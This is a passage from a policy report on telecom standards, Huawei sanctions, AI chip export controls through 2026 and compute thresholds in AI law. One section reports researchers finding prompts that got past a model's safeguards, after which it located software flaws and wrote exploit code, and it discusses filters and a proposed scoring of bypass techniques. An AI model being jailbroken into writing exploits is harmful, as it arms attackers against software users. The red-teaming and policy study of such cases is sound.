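- To work out *u₁*, it needs both transmissions, so it fails with probability 1 − (1 − *ε*)² = 2*ε* − *ε*².
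- Once it knows *u₁*, either transmission reveals *u₂*, so it fails with probability *ε*².

If *ε* is 0.5, the two probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Repeating the step gives 0.94, 0.56, 0.44 and 0.06. After many rounds, almost every position is either nearly useless or nearly perfect, and the sender puts the message only in the good ones.

At first, companies' preferences crossed national lines. Nokia, Samsung and Qualcomm preferred LDPC, as did the Chinese companies ZTE, Xiaomi and OPPO, while Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone supported polar codes alongside Huawei. In October 2016 AccelerComm, Ericsson and others warned of "significant risk" in polar codes in *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016). No commercial product used polar codes yet, and the companies were unsure how much chip area and energy a fast decoder would need.

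3GPP chose LDPC codes to protect the data itself, where speed matters most. It chose polar codes for control information, the short messages a phone and a network use to manage their connection (*Design of Polar Codes in 5G New Radio*, 2018). A Chinese blog post, *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容*, dates the decision on Huawei's proposal to a meeting in Reno in November 2016 and lists ZTE, Xiaomi and OPPO among the proposal's supporters. All three had apparently changed their position and accepted a role for polar codes.

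Patriotic pressure may have influenced some companies. Defense One (2021) reports a speaker's account of a Lenovo delegate who voted for Qualcomm's proposal, faced an "epic backlash in China for being unpatriotic" and later switched to Huawei's. Lenovo's co-founder promised that the company would never again vote against China's preferred standard. The account is second-hand, and the compromise had a sound technical basis because polar codes work well for short messages. Still, 3GPP's consensus is supposed to reflect technical merit, and a promise to vote with one's country undermines that.

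Huawei thus got a technology it had championed into 5G phones everywhere, including American ones. But this gave Huawei no say over who could make those phones, and it did not put a secret weakness in them, because the specification, unlike the ciphers in GSM, was public.

### New IP

Huawei was more ambitious at the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. In September 2019, it proposed a large project on "New IP", with support from two Chinese phone operators and a Chinese research institute, according to NANOG's *Proposals at ITU-T for Internet Evolution Raise Serious Concerns; According to ISOC*. The project aimed to develop protocols that could replace the ones the internet runs on. Supporters argued that future uses such as holographic calls would need faster and more precisely timed connections than today's internet can guarantee.

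The IETF, which maintains the existing protocols, replied on 30 March 2020 in a text that China's academic network published in Chinese and English (CERNET, 2020). The IETF wrote that a top-down replacement would probably create isolated networks, and that it had seen no evidence that the existing protocols could not evolve to meet the same needs. It added that it held the copyright and the right to make changes, and asked the ITU not to take up proposals for altering its protocols until its own members had discussed them.

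Huawei renamed its New IP proposal in July 2020, and the internet still runs on the IETF's protocols. The Internet Governance Project (2020), a research group, thought the alarm was exaggerated because New IP was never a defined protocol, and it attributed much of the alarm to Huawei's involvement. An unfinished design was unlikely to displace a working system, but if it had succeeded, a government that wanted more control over the internet could have used it.

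Huawei had chosen the ITU, where governments have a formal role, but the engineers and companies that run the internet could ignore what it decided. The ITU has more influence in parts of Africa and Asia, where some governments adopt its standards as policy. Huawei employees have also chaired ITU groups on AI standards, so the company may have more success at the ITU on newer subjects such as AI.

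### The Entity List and chips made abroad

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List, which names organisations that officials have reasonable cause to consider a threat to American security or foreign policy. A committee drawn mainly from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The committee relied partly on an indictment that accused Huawei of breaking American law and deceiving investigators. By August 2020 the list included 152 Huawei affiliates.

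Anyone supplying Huawei with goods or technology covered by American export rules now needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse. But up to a quarter of rural American phone companies used Huawei equipment, according to industry comments cited in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). The Commerce Department therefore issued a temporary licence to keep existing networks running, and extended it until August 2020.

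The listing also left a large gap, because it alone did not block sales to Huawei of chips designed in China and made in Taiwan, which did not come from the United States. Huawei's chip-design unit, HiSilicon, paid outside manufacturers to make its chips. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Imposes Additional Trade Restrictions on Huawei* explains that these manufacturers used American software and technology. In May 2020 the Commerce Department used this dependence to extend its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

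The first version mainly caught chips that Huawei had designed or specified. Huawei could still buy similar chips designed by somebody else, so officials widened the rule in August. From then on, a foreign-made chip needed an American licence if it met two conditions:

1. It was a direct product of certain American technology or software, or came from a factory whose essential equipment was such a product.
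2. The seller knew that it would go into something Huawei made or bought, or help to produce it, or that Huawei was a party to the sale.

A Taiwanese factory with such equipment therefore needed US permission to supply Huawei, no matter who had designed the chip. CoCom had needed its members' unanimous approval for a sensitive sale, but the United States could now act alone because manufacturers had few alternatives to its technology. But it required those manufacturers to know a lot about their customers, and some asked how they could trace such complicated supply chains.

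Companies also questioned what the rule was meant to achieve. One industry association wanted an exemption for kinds of chip on sale since 2011 or earlier. Another commenter argued that if officials wanted to stop Huawei from designing its own chips, they should let it buy ordinary American ones that foreign suppliers could match. Officials rejected both requests. The second objection was serious, because a company that can't buy chips has a stronger reason to find a way to make them. Huawei was already trying to do so, and officials wrote that the August changes addressed, among other things, efforts to use a factory's American-derived design rules to make "indigenous chipsets".

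Officials did allow case-by-case review of applications for chips that could support only equipment below the level of 5G. They based this exception on a distinction from the mobile standards that Huawei had helped to write.

### When export rules reached the standards meetings

Export rules cover information as well as goods, including spoken information, so an American engineer who explained a technical proposal in a 3GPP meeting might be exporting technology to Huawei's delegates. The Commerce Department's first temporary licence allowed companies to work with Huawei on 5G standards. In August 2019 officials removed that permission because they thought existing rules were sufficient. For a short time that year, 3GPP chairs had to read out a statement on compliance with American export rules.

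Many companies were unsure what they could say, and some held back. The Commerce Department tried three times to reassure them:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Companies could share low-level technology with Huawei in standards organisations without a licence |
| September 2022 | The exemption covered everyone on the Entity List, and added some software and encryption technology |
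| July 2024 | Qualifying exchanges for published standards fell outside the export rules altogether |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of “Technology” to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) explained that the first exemption was meant to get American proposals full consideration in standards bodies where Huawei remained active. But the exemption did not cover other listed organisations, and companies could not always tell whether any were taking part.

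The second exemption, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain “Items” to Entities on the Entity List* (2022), dealt with that problem but did not override other restrictions based on who would use a technology or for what. Between the first exemption and 2024, officials added more than 400 organisations to the list under such restrictions. One commenter expected its organisation's lawyers to forbid attendance at any meeting where a listed party might be present.

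The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) conceded that American companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and that those bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to meet. It concluded that losing influence over standards threatened national security far more than sharing low-level technology did. Most of the evidence came from companies and associations that wanted looser rules, and they did not measure how many proposals they had withheld. Still, the bureau had little reason to exaggerate the harm done by its own rules.

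IEEE ComSoc's *ABI Research* (2023) still ranked Huawei with Ericsson and Nokia as a leader in both submitted and approved 5G contributions. For a time, therefore, the Entity List may have weakened American companies in the standards bodies more than it weakened Huawei.

### Huawei and the four tests

The chip controls restricted Huawei against its will, along with foreign manufacturers that relied on American technology, but they could not restrict a supplier that managed without that technology. Every maker of 5G phones, including American companies, had to use polar codes, which Huawei had championed. But Huawei could not use 5G to deny those companies anything comparable to a chip, and WAPI and New IP show that a standard has little effect on companies with a workable alternative.

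Neither the chip controls nor the standards were closely tied to a specific danger. Officials targeted Huawei as a company and deliberately set no lower limit on how advanced a chip had to be, so a part for an ordinary phone could need the same licence as one for a sensitive network. The choice of an error-correcting code was technically exact, but it governed how phones recover messages and put no limits on what people do with them.

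The threat of punishment led law-abiding suppliers to obey the chip controls, but it also led companies to avoid standards discussions that officials wanted them to join. Companies followed the 5G standard without such a threat, because a phone with the wrong error-correcting code can't read the network's control messages.

The 2016 choice of codes has lasted. 3GPP's *FL summary #2 for AI 11.4.1 on Control Channel Coding* (August 2025) took both LDPC and polar codes as the starting point for 6G. By contrast, officials had to rewrite the May 2020 chip rule after three months, and in 2024 they were still repairing the effects of Huawei's 2019 listing on standards work. How long the controls can hold back a company like Huawei depends on how soon Chinese factories can replace the American technology, and the controls guarantee those factories a customer.

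## Export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The restrictions on Huawei applied to one company and its affiliates. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs most American export controls, began requiring a licence to ship the most powerful AI chips to any buyer in China, and officials would normally refuse it. The rule set a performance limit, as Cold War controls had, and BIS has changed the limit or the exceptions almost every year since.

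### Two limits and the chips that met them

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached two limits, one of which was a processing score of 4,800. BIS later named this score total processing performance (TPP). It is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. It does 8-bit operations twice as fast, so they give the same score.

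The second limit was on interconnect, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Officials set it at 600 gigabytes per second, the A100's rate. Developers train large models by dividing the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slower links should hamper a big training run without affecting a buyer who needs only a few chips.

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its interconnect cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, a similarly modified version of the much faster H100. Both chips calculated as fast as the originals and complied with the rule as written. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report. Its engineers had reorganised the work to need less communication between chips, so the rule's limit on interconnect speed gave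 little protection.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains, the new rule kept the China-wide licensing requirement but changed the technical limits. Officials dropped the interconnect test, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself. They added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop makers from selling several small, efficient chips that a customer could combine. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 also fell under the strictest controls. A milder set of controls applied in two cases:

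- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Nvidia then built the H20, which stayed just outside both. The scores below follow from Nvidia's published specifications:

| Chip | TPP | Density | Interconnect (GB/s) | Under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
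| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Free | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |

The H20's TPP is about 15 percent of the H100's, but the chip reads its memory faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. This matters when a model generates text, because the chip then spends much of its time fetching weights from memory rather than calculating. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running models. TPP does not take memory into account. As with MTOPS, officials had measured only one kind of performance, and a manufacturer found customers for a chip that was strong in another.

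### The AI Diffusion Rule

By the end of 2024, officials were also worried about chips reaching China through other countries. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended licensing worldwide and divided countries into three groups. Close allies could have bought freely, and countries under an American arms embargo could have expected refusal. Most others would have had national quotas, with larger allowances for buyers that met security conditions.

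Small orders did not count towards the quotas. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, one buyer could receive chips with up to 26,900,000 TPP a year under this exception. That is about 1,700 H100s.

The rule also created the first export category for model weights. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted those whose weights anyone could download. The category filled a gap, because chip controls do little to stop someone from using stolen weights.

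Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but the government abandoned it two days earlier. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement "in the future". The replacement took eighteen months, during which the old text stayed in the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies could not tell which parts of the old text still applied, since some had only restated earlier guidance.

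### Selling the H20 and the H200

The Trump administration changed its policy on chip exports to China more than once. Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes how the rules tightened from December 2024 to April 2025. In April, BIS wrote to Nvidia that exporting the H20, or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect speed, required a licence. In July the government said it would grant those licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. By then, Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

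President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The H200 has the same processing score (TPP) as the H100, more than six times the H20's, and its memory is faster than the H100's. BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips still needed a licence, but officials would now judge each application on its merits, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory speed was below 6.5 terabytes per second.

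Under the text in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers, and Chinese buyers must screen their own customers to keep out prohibited users. A laboratory must also test each shipment before it leaves the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a tariff introduced at the same time on chips in the same performance range. Because chips made in Taiwan had to enter the United States for testing, the tariff gave the government a share of each sale.

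Supporters argued that these sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and take customers from Huawei. That is a coherent commercial strategy, but it is hard to reconcile with a policy of denying China computing power. If the H100's computing power was too dangerous for China in 2023, the H200's was still too dangerous in 2026, even if Nvidia sold twice as many to Americans.

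### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could rent remote access to one in Malaysia. The data centre's owner imported the chips, and the Chinese customer only sent instructions and received results. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, calls remote access a loophole that China had used for years.

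The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for some chip exports, but not for renting out access to the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), more than 20 countries, including China, are under such an embargo. A local subsidiary of a Chinese parent company counts as Chinese.

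Morrison Foerster explains that data centre owners who find Chinese customers after the chips arrive also need a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. Several sites count as one if a network lets them share work. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Officials exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or posts, because they saw no comparable security threat in them.

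A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt in these five countries if suppliers file monthly reports, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can get chips more easily than a Malaysian one. BIS also threatens import restrictions and further licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion.

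The rule also tightens checks on chip factories. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless the factory can show otherwise, and it has now removed some ways for designers in restricted countries to overcome this presumption. BIS had reason for concern because in 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a chip made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors, four years after the United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC.

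BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the category for model weights. Exporters may notice little change, since nobody had enforced that category, but the US control list no longer has an entry specifically for frontier model weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule on remote access to AI chips but did not write it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. An expert quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) said they had never seen that happen before.

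### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

The data-centre limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s, each of which scores 15,832. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100s draw at least 25 megawatts, so 760 would draw about one megawatt. That is too little power to distinguish the site from an ordinary data centre, so inspectors would have to rely mostly on records.

At 16-bit precision, dividing the limit by 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so a realistic figure is about 40 percent of the peak:

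7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

A run of 10²⁵ operations would then take 10²⁵ / (3 × 10¹⁷), or about 33 million seconds. Developers who train at 8-bit precision can roughly halve the time, because the chips do those operations twice as fast:

| Size of training run | At 16 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 386 days | 193 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

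A company that stays under the limit can therefore train a model with 10²⁵ operations in about a year, but not one with 10²⁶, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled weights, in any useful time. Better algorithms will weaken the limit, however. The slowest rate of progress given in *The Closing Window* is a threefold saving in compute each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations two years from now would match one of nearly 10²⁶ today.

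The company could also rent just under 12,000,000 TPP at each of ten unconnected data centres. It could not easily train one model across all ten, because the network needed to do so would make them count as a single site. But it could run separate experiments at each, or serve a finished model to customers from all ten. The limit therefore restricts large training runs much more than it restricts the use of existing models.

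### An export order for a model

Five months before BIS repealed the weights category, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two American models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without using that category. Anthropic had released both on 9 June 2026, built on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

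The department's order reached Anthropic three days later, at 5:21 p.m. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

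Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. Given these prompts, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including older ones of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. If so, the order denied foreign attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check.

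Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, and a rule against exports that might serve the military intelligence agencies of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported ability to find and exploit flaws gave officials a factual reason to worry about those agencies, but it knows of no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world on that basis.

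Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the department's theory. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export only if it involves a "release" of that technology. Someone who uses Fable over the internet sees its answers but not its weights. The government could reply that a competitor can train its own model on those answers, which is known as distillation. The essay argues that this reply is weak because people can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the export rules exclude object code from this kind of export. The argument is persuasive, but no court had tested it when the department withdrew the order, although an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June.

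The order lasted eighteen days. On 26 June the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which cited Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic adds that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed its safeguards were very strong.

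Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

The department could stop the models within hours, but it had no agreed test for deciding whether to stop them or when to let them return. An export order can get a developer to negotiate, but someone still has to write the standard the developer must meet. Anthropic and several other companies have since started to draft one. They propose to score each technique for bypassing safeguards on four points: how much capability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on the first point.

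### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Renting chips abroad was an open business, but smuggling was already illegal. A typical smuggler sets up a company in a third country, orders chips in its name and ships them on to China. Nobody can count this trade directly, and the available estimates rest on different kinds of evidence:

- In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They worked largely from press reports and other public traces of the trade, and the wide range reflects how much they had to guess.
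- The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings and spoke to people involved in the deals. It concluded in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the government restricted the H20.
- American prosecutors announced a case in December 2025 over at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Evidence of this kind is the firmest, but it covers only people who got caught.

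The median estimate for 2024 is 140,000 smuggled chips. If they were as powerful as H100s, that is 184 times the number a data centre may now rent to Chinese companies without its supplier needing a licence. Even the low estimate would be enough for 13 data centres at that limit. However, the estimates don't cover who ended up with the chips, and 140,000 chips spread among hundreds of small buyers would be of little use for training a frontier model.

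The largest known inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of the chips may have ended up in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive who had reportedly helped arrange those deals. House Democrats are seeking records to find out whether officials mishandled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published shortly before the new rule, suggested that the rule might help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

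The $12 billion is the value of the deals, and it should not all be counted as smuggling, because nobody has established publicly how many of the chips left Southeast Asia. Chinese companies could also have rented chips in a Singaporean or Malaysian data centre, which BIS's earlier opinions had treated as outside export law. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's statements about the legality of past rentals contestable, so the courts may have to decide which rentals were legal. Still, the inquiry shows how hard it is to track chips once they leave the manufacturer, even when a single buyer spends billions of dollars.

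### Chinese chips

The controls also gave Chinese developers a reason to buy from Huawei, whose Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Huawei's researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained a model called Pangu Ultra on 8,192 Ascend chips. It had 135 billion weights and learned from 13.2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that took

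6 × 1.35 × 10¹¹ × 1.32 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations,

or a little more than the data-centre limit allows in a year. A Chinese company had thus done a training run of that size without Nvidia.

Companies that do without Nvidia's chips may still depend on foreign factories, since TechInsights had found a TSMC-made chip in an Ascend processor. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train its next model on Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training, while keeping Ascend for running the model. Chinese factories also lack ASML's EUV machines, so they struggle to make the most advanced chips in large numbers. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

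BIS also tried to limit the market for Huawei's Ascend chips. On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, it warned companies that using certain Ascend chips risked breaking American export law. Nvidia has since stopped selling its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H20, H100 and H200, in China. This reduces the computing power available to Chinese developers for now, but it also gives Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought American chips.

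### How far behind the open models are

If the controls work, Chinese models should fall behind. The best available comparisons are indirect because they are between open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models, which companies offer only as a service. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who writes about language models, used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. Epoch AI had estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

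Some people take the gap as a sign that the controls have failed. After four years of restrictions, a Chinese company could publish a model only months behind the best American ones, and anyone can download it, including people whom no exporter would supply. DeepSeek's work with the H800 also supports the argument that Chinese engineers learned to use fewer chips because chips were scarce. On this view, the controls gave the United States a short delay but created a competitor to Nvidia.

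Defenders of the controls reply that the gap would be smaller, or would have closed, if Chinese developers could buy as many chips as they liked. Benchmark scores also don't measure how many copies of a model its owner can run. Chinese companies own only a small share of the world's AI compute, which limits how many customers they can serve and how many experiments they can try. Raschka's comparison also leaves out American companies' unreleased models, so the actual gap may be larger.

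Neither argument can be settled without knowing what would have happened with no controls. In Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, twice as far as the Chinese one, although Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips. The lag of open models evidently depends heavily on which companies choose to release their best work, so it is a poor measure of what chip controls achieve, which is a problem for both sides.

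For dangerous capabilities, the cybersecurity figure matters more than the general one. A delay of six or seven months would be useful if software companies spent it fixing the flaws that the newest closed models can find. After that, chip export controls can do little about an open model that can find the same flaws.

### What denying chips leaves alone

Denying chips to China does not change how models behave in places that have plenty of chips. None of the chip rules requires a developer in California to test a model for dangerous capabilities, protect its weights or delay a release.

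The June order was the only time export law led an American developer to change a safeguard. It worked by threatening the company's access to foreign users and staff, and chip supply played no part. The order was a secret letter to one company, so it gave competitors no rule to follow. A group of House members questioned what this new use of export powers meant for the rest of the industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

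### The chip rules against the four tests

The controls have unusual reach abroad because Nvidia and TSMC have few rivals. They restrict Chinese developers who never agreed to them, and since November they have also covered data centres in countries that may not share American aims. They do not restrict the American companies that build the most capable models, and they exempt those companies from some of the new licence requirements abroad. They also cannot stop someone from downloading an open-weight model and running it on chips already in the country.

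Officials have made the controls more precise since 2022. The performance density limit caught small, efficient chips that a limit on speed alone would have missed, and the exemption for recommender systems is based on how customers use their computing power. But TPP still measures a chip's speed rather than a model's abilities, and the H20 showed how much a buyer could gain from features that TPP did not measure. The order against Anthropic named exact models but barred all foreigners from them, regardless of their nationality or the risk they posed.

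Prosecutors have charged smugglers, and companies that want to keep buying American chips have good reason to obey the controls, but detection is weaker. The November rule depends on exporters knowing who owns their customers' customers, and a data centre near the limit is small enough to hide among ordinary ones. The proposed Chip Security Act would require chips to report their location, which might help inspectors find diverted hardware.

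The limits have changed much faster than those in the mobile phone standards, mostly because of political decisions. Ordinary computers undid the Cold War controls by overtaking their limits, which officials kept raising in response. Officials set the AI limit at 4,800 in 2022 and kept it in 2023, and cheap, uncontrollable chips did not become common enough to force them to abandon it. But the government weakened the controls when it dropped the Diffusion Rule before anyone had to comply with it, reversed the H20 ban after three months, and in 2026 opened the way for sales of a chip that scores more than three times the limit.

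## Compute thresholds and controls built into chips, 2023 to 2026

Export rules left American developers free to buy as many chips as they could afford and to train what they liked on them. From 2023, governments began regulating those developers too, through compute thresholds, which are amounts of computing power above which a rule applies. These training thresholds determine which developers must assess their models, publish their safety plans or report accidents, whereas export thresholds limit who may have a chip.

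Lawmakers wanted to identify risky models early. A developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do until after training, but it has to plan the compute months ahead. Outsiders can also estimate the total compute from the number of chips and the length of the run. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 20,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 15 days and 10²⁶ in about five months.

### The thresholds in law

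Four measures set the pattern:

| Measure | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the Commerce Department on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | A presumption that the model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties | Duties apply since August 2025 |
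| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶, counting later fine-tuning | A published report before release, and reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | 10²⁶ | Published safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The two state laws also use a revenue threshold. California requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and New York's amended act uses the same figure. None of the four measures forbids large training runs. If a harmless model exceeds a compute threshold, its developer loses some time on paperwork, so lawmakers can set the threshold fairly low.

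The American order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because such models can be dangerous at a much smaller size. AlphaFold 2 would still have fallen below it. The order also required reports on any computing cluster with fast enough networking and a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster would have about 100,000 H100s, more than 130 times the data-centre limit in the November 2026 export rule.

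*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the order proved compute reporting to be administratively workable, even for cloud companies. The evidence for this is weak. Some developers did report, but the rule for cloud companies was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order, and nobody tested whether the reports were complete or honest. Ansari concedes that the reports were not tested, and adds that no government has its own technical means of checking the compute figures it receives.

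### How quickly a training threshold ages

A threshold on training compute works only if the models above it are more dangerous than the ones below. The main difficulty is algorithmic efficiency, since better algorithms keep cutting the compute that a given capability takes. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a common scale and estimated that the saving was about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, then after *t* years it takes

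10²⁶ / 6ᵗ operations.

The last column below gives the number of H100s that could do the work in five months:

| Years later | Operations needed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 20,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3,300 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 560 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 90 |

If the compute needed for the capability falls sixfold a year, it drops below the threshold in the American state laws almost at once and below the one for the European presumption after about 15 months. After two years, the capability needs fewer chips than the roughly 760 H100s that the November export rule allows in one data centre. At that rate, the compute needed falls a thousandfold in less than four years, whereas the Cold War limits, measured in MTOPS, took nine years to rise by nearly that factor.

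The sixfold figure is an average over many skills and could be too high or too low for any particular danger. But other evidence also suggests that efficiency has recently mattered a lot. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed the most to recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

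Kaplan's figures imply that a model can be among the best in the world and still not count as a frontier model under California's and New York's laws, unless the compute used for fine-tuning takes its total above the threshold. Anthropic may publish the same reports for such a model anyway, but the threshold would not be the reason. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high, so regulators may find it hard to check a developer's figures from outside.

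Progress may also be accelerating. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research.

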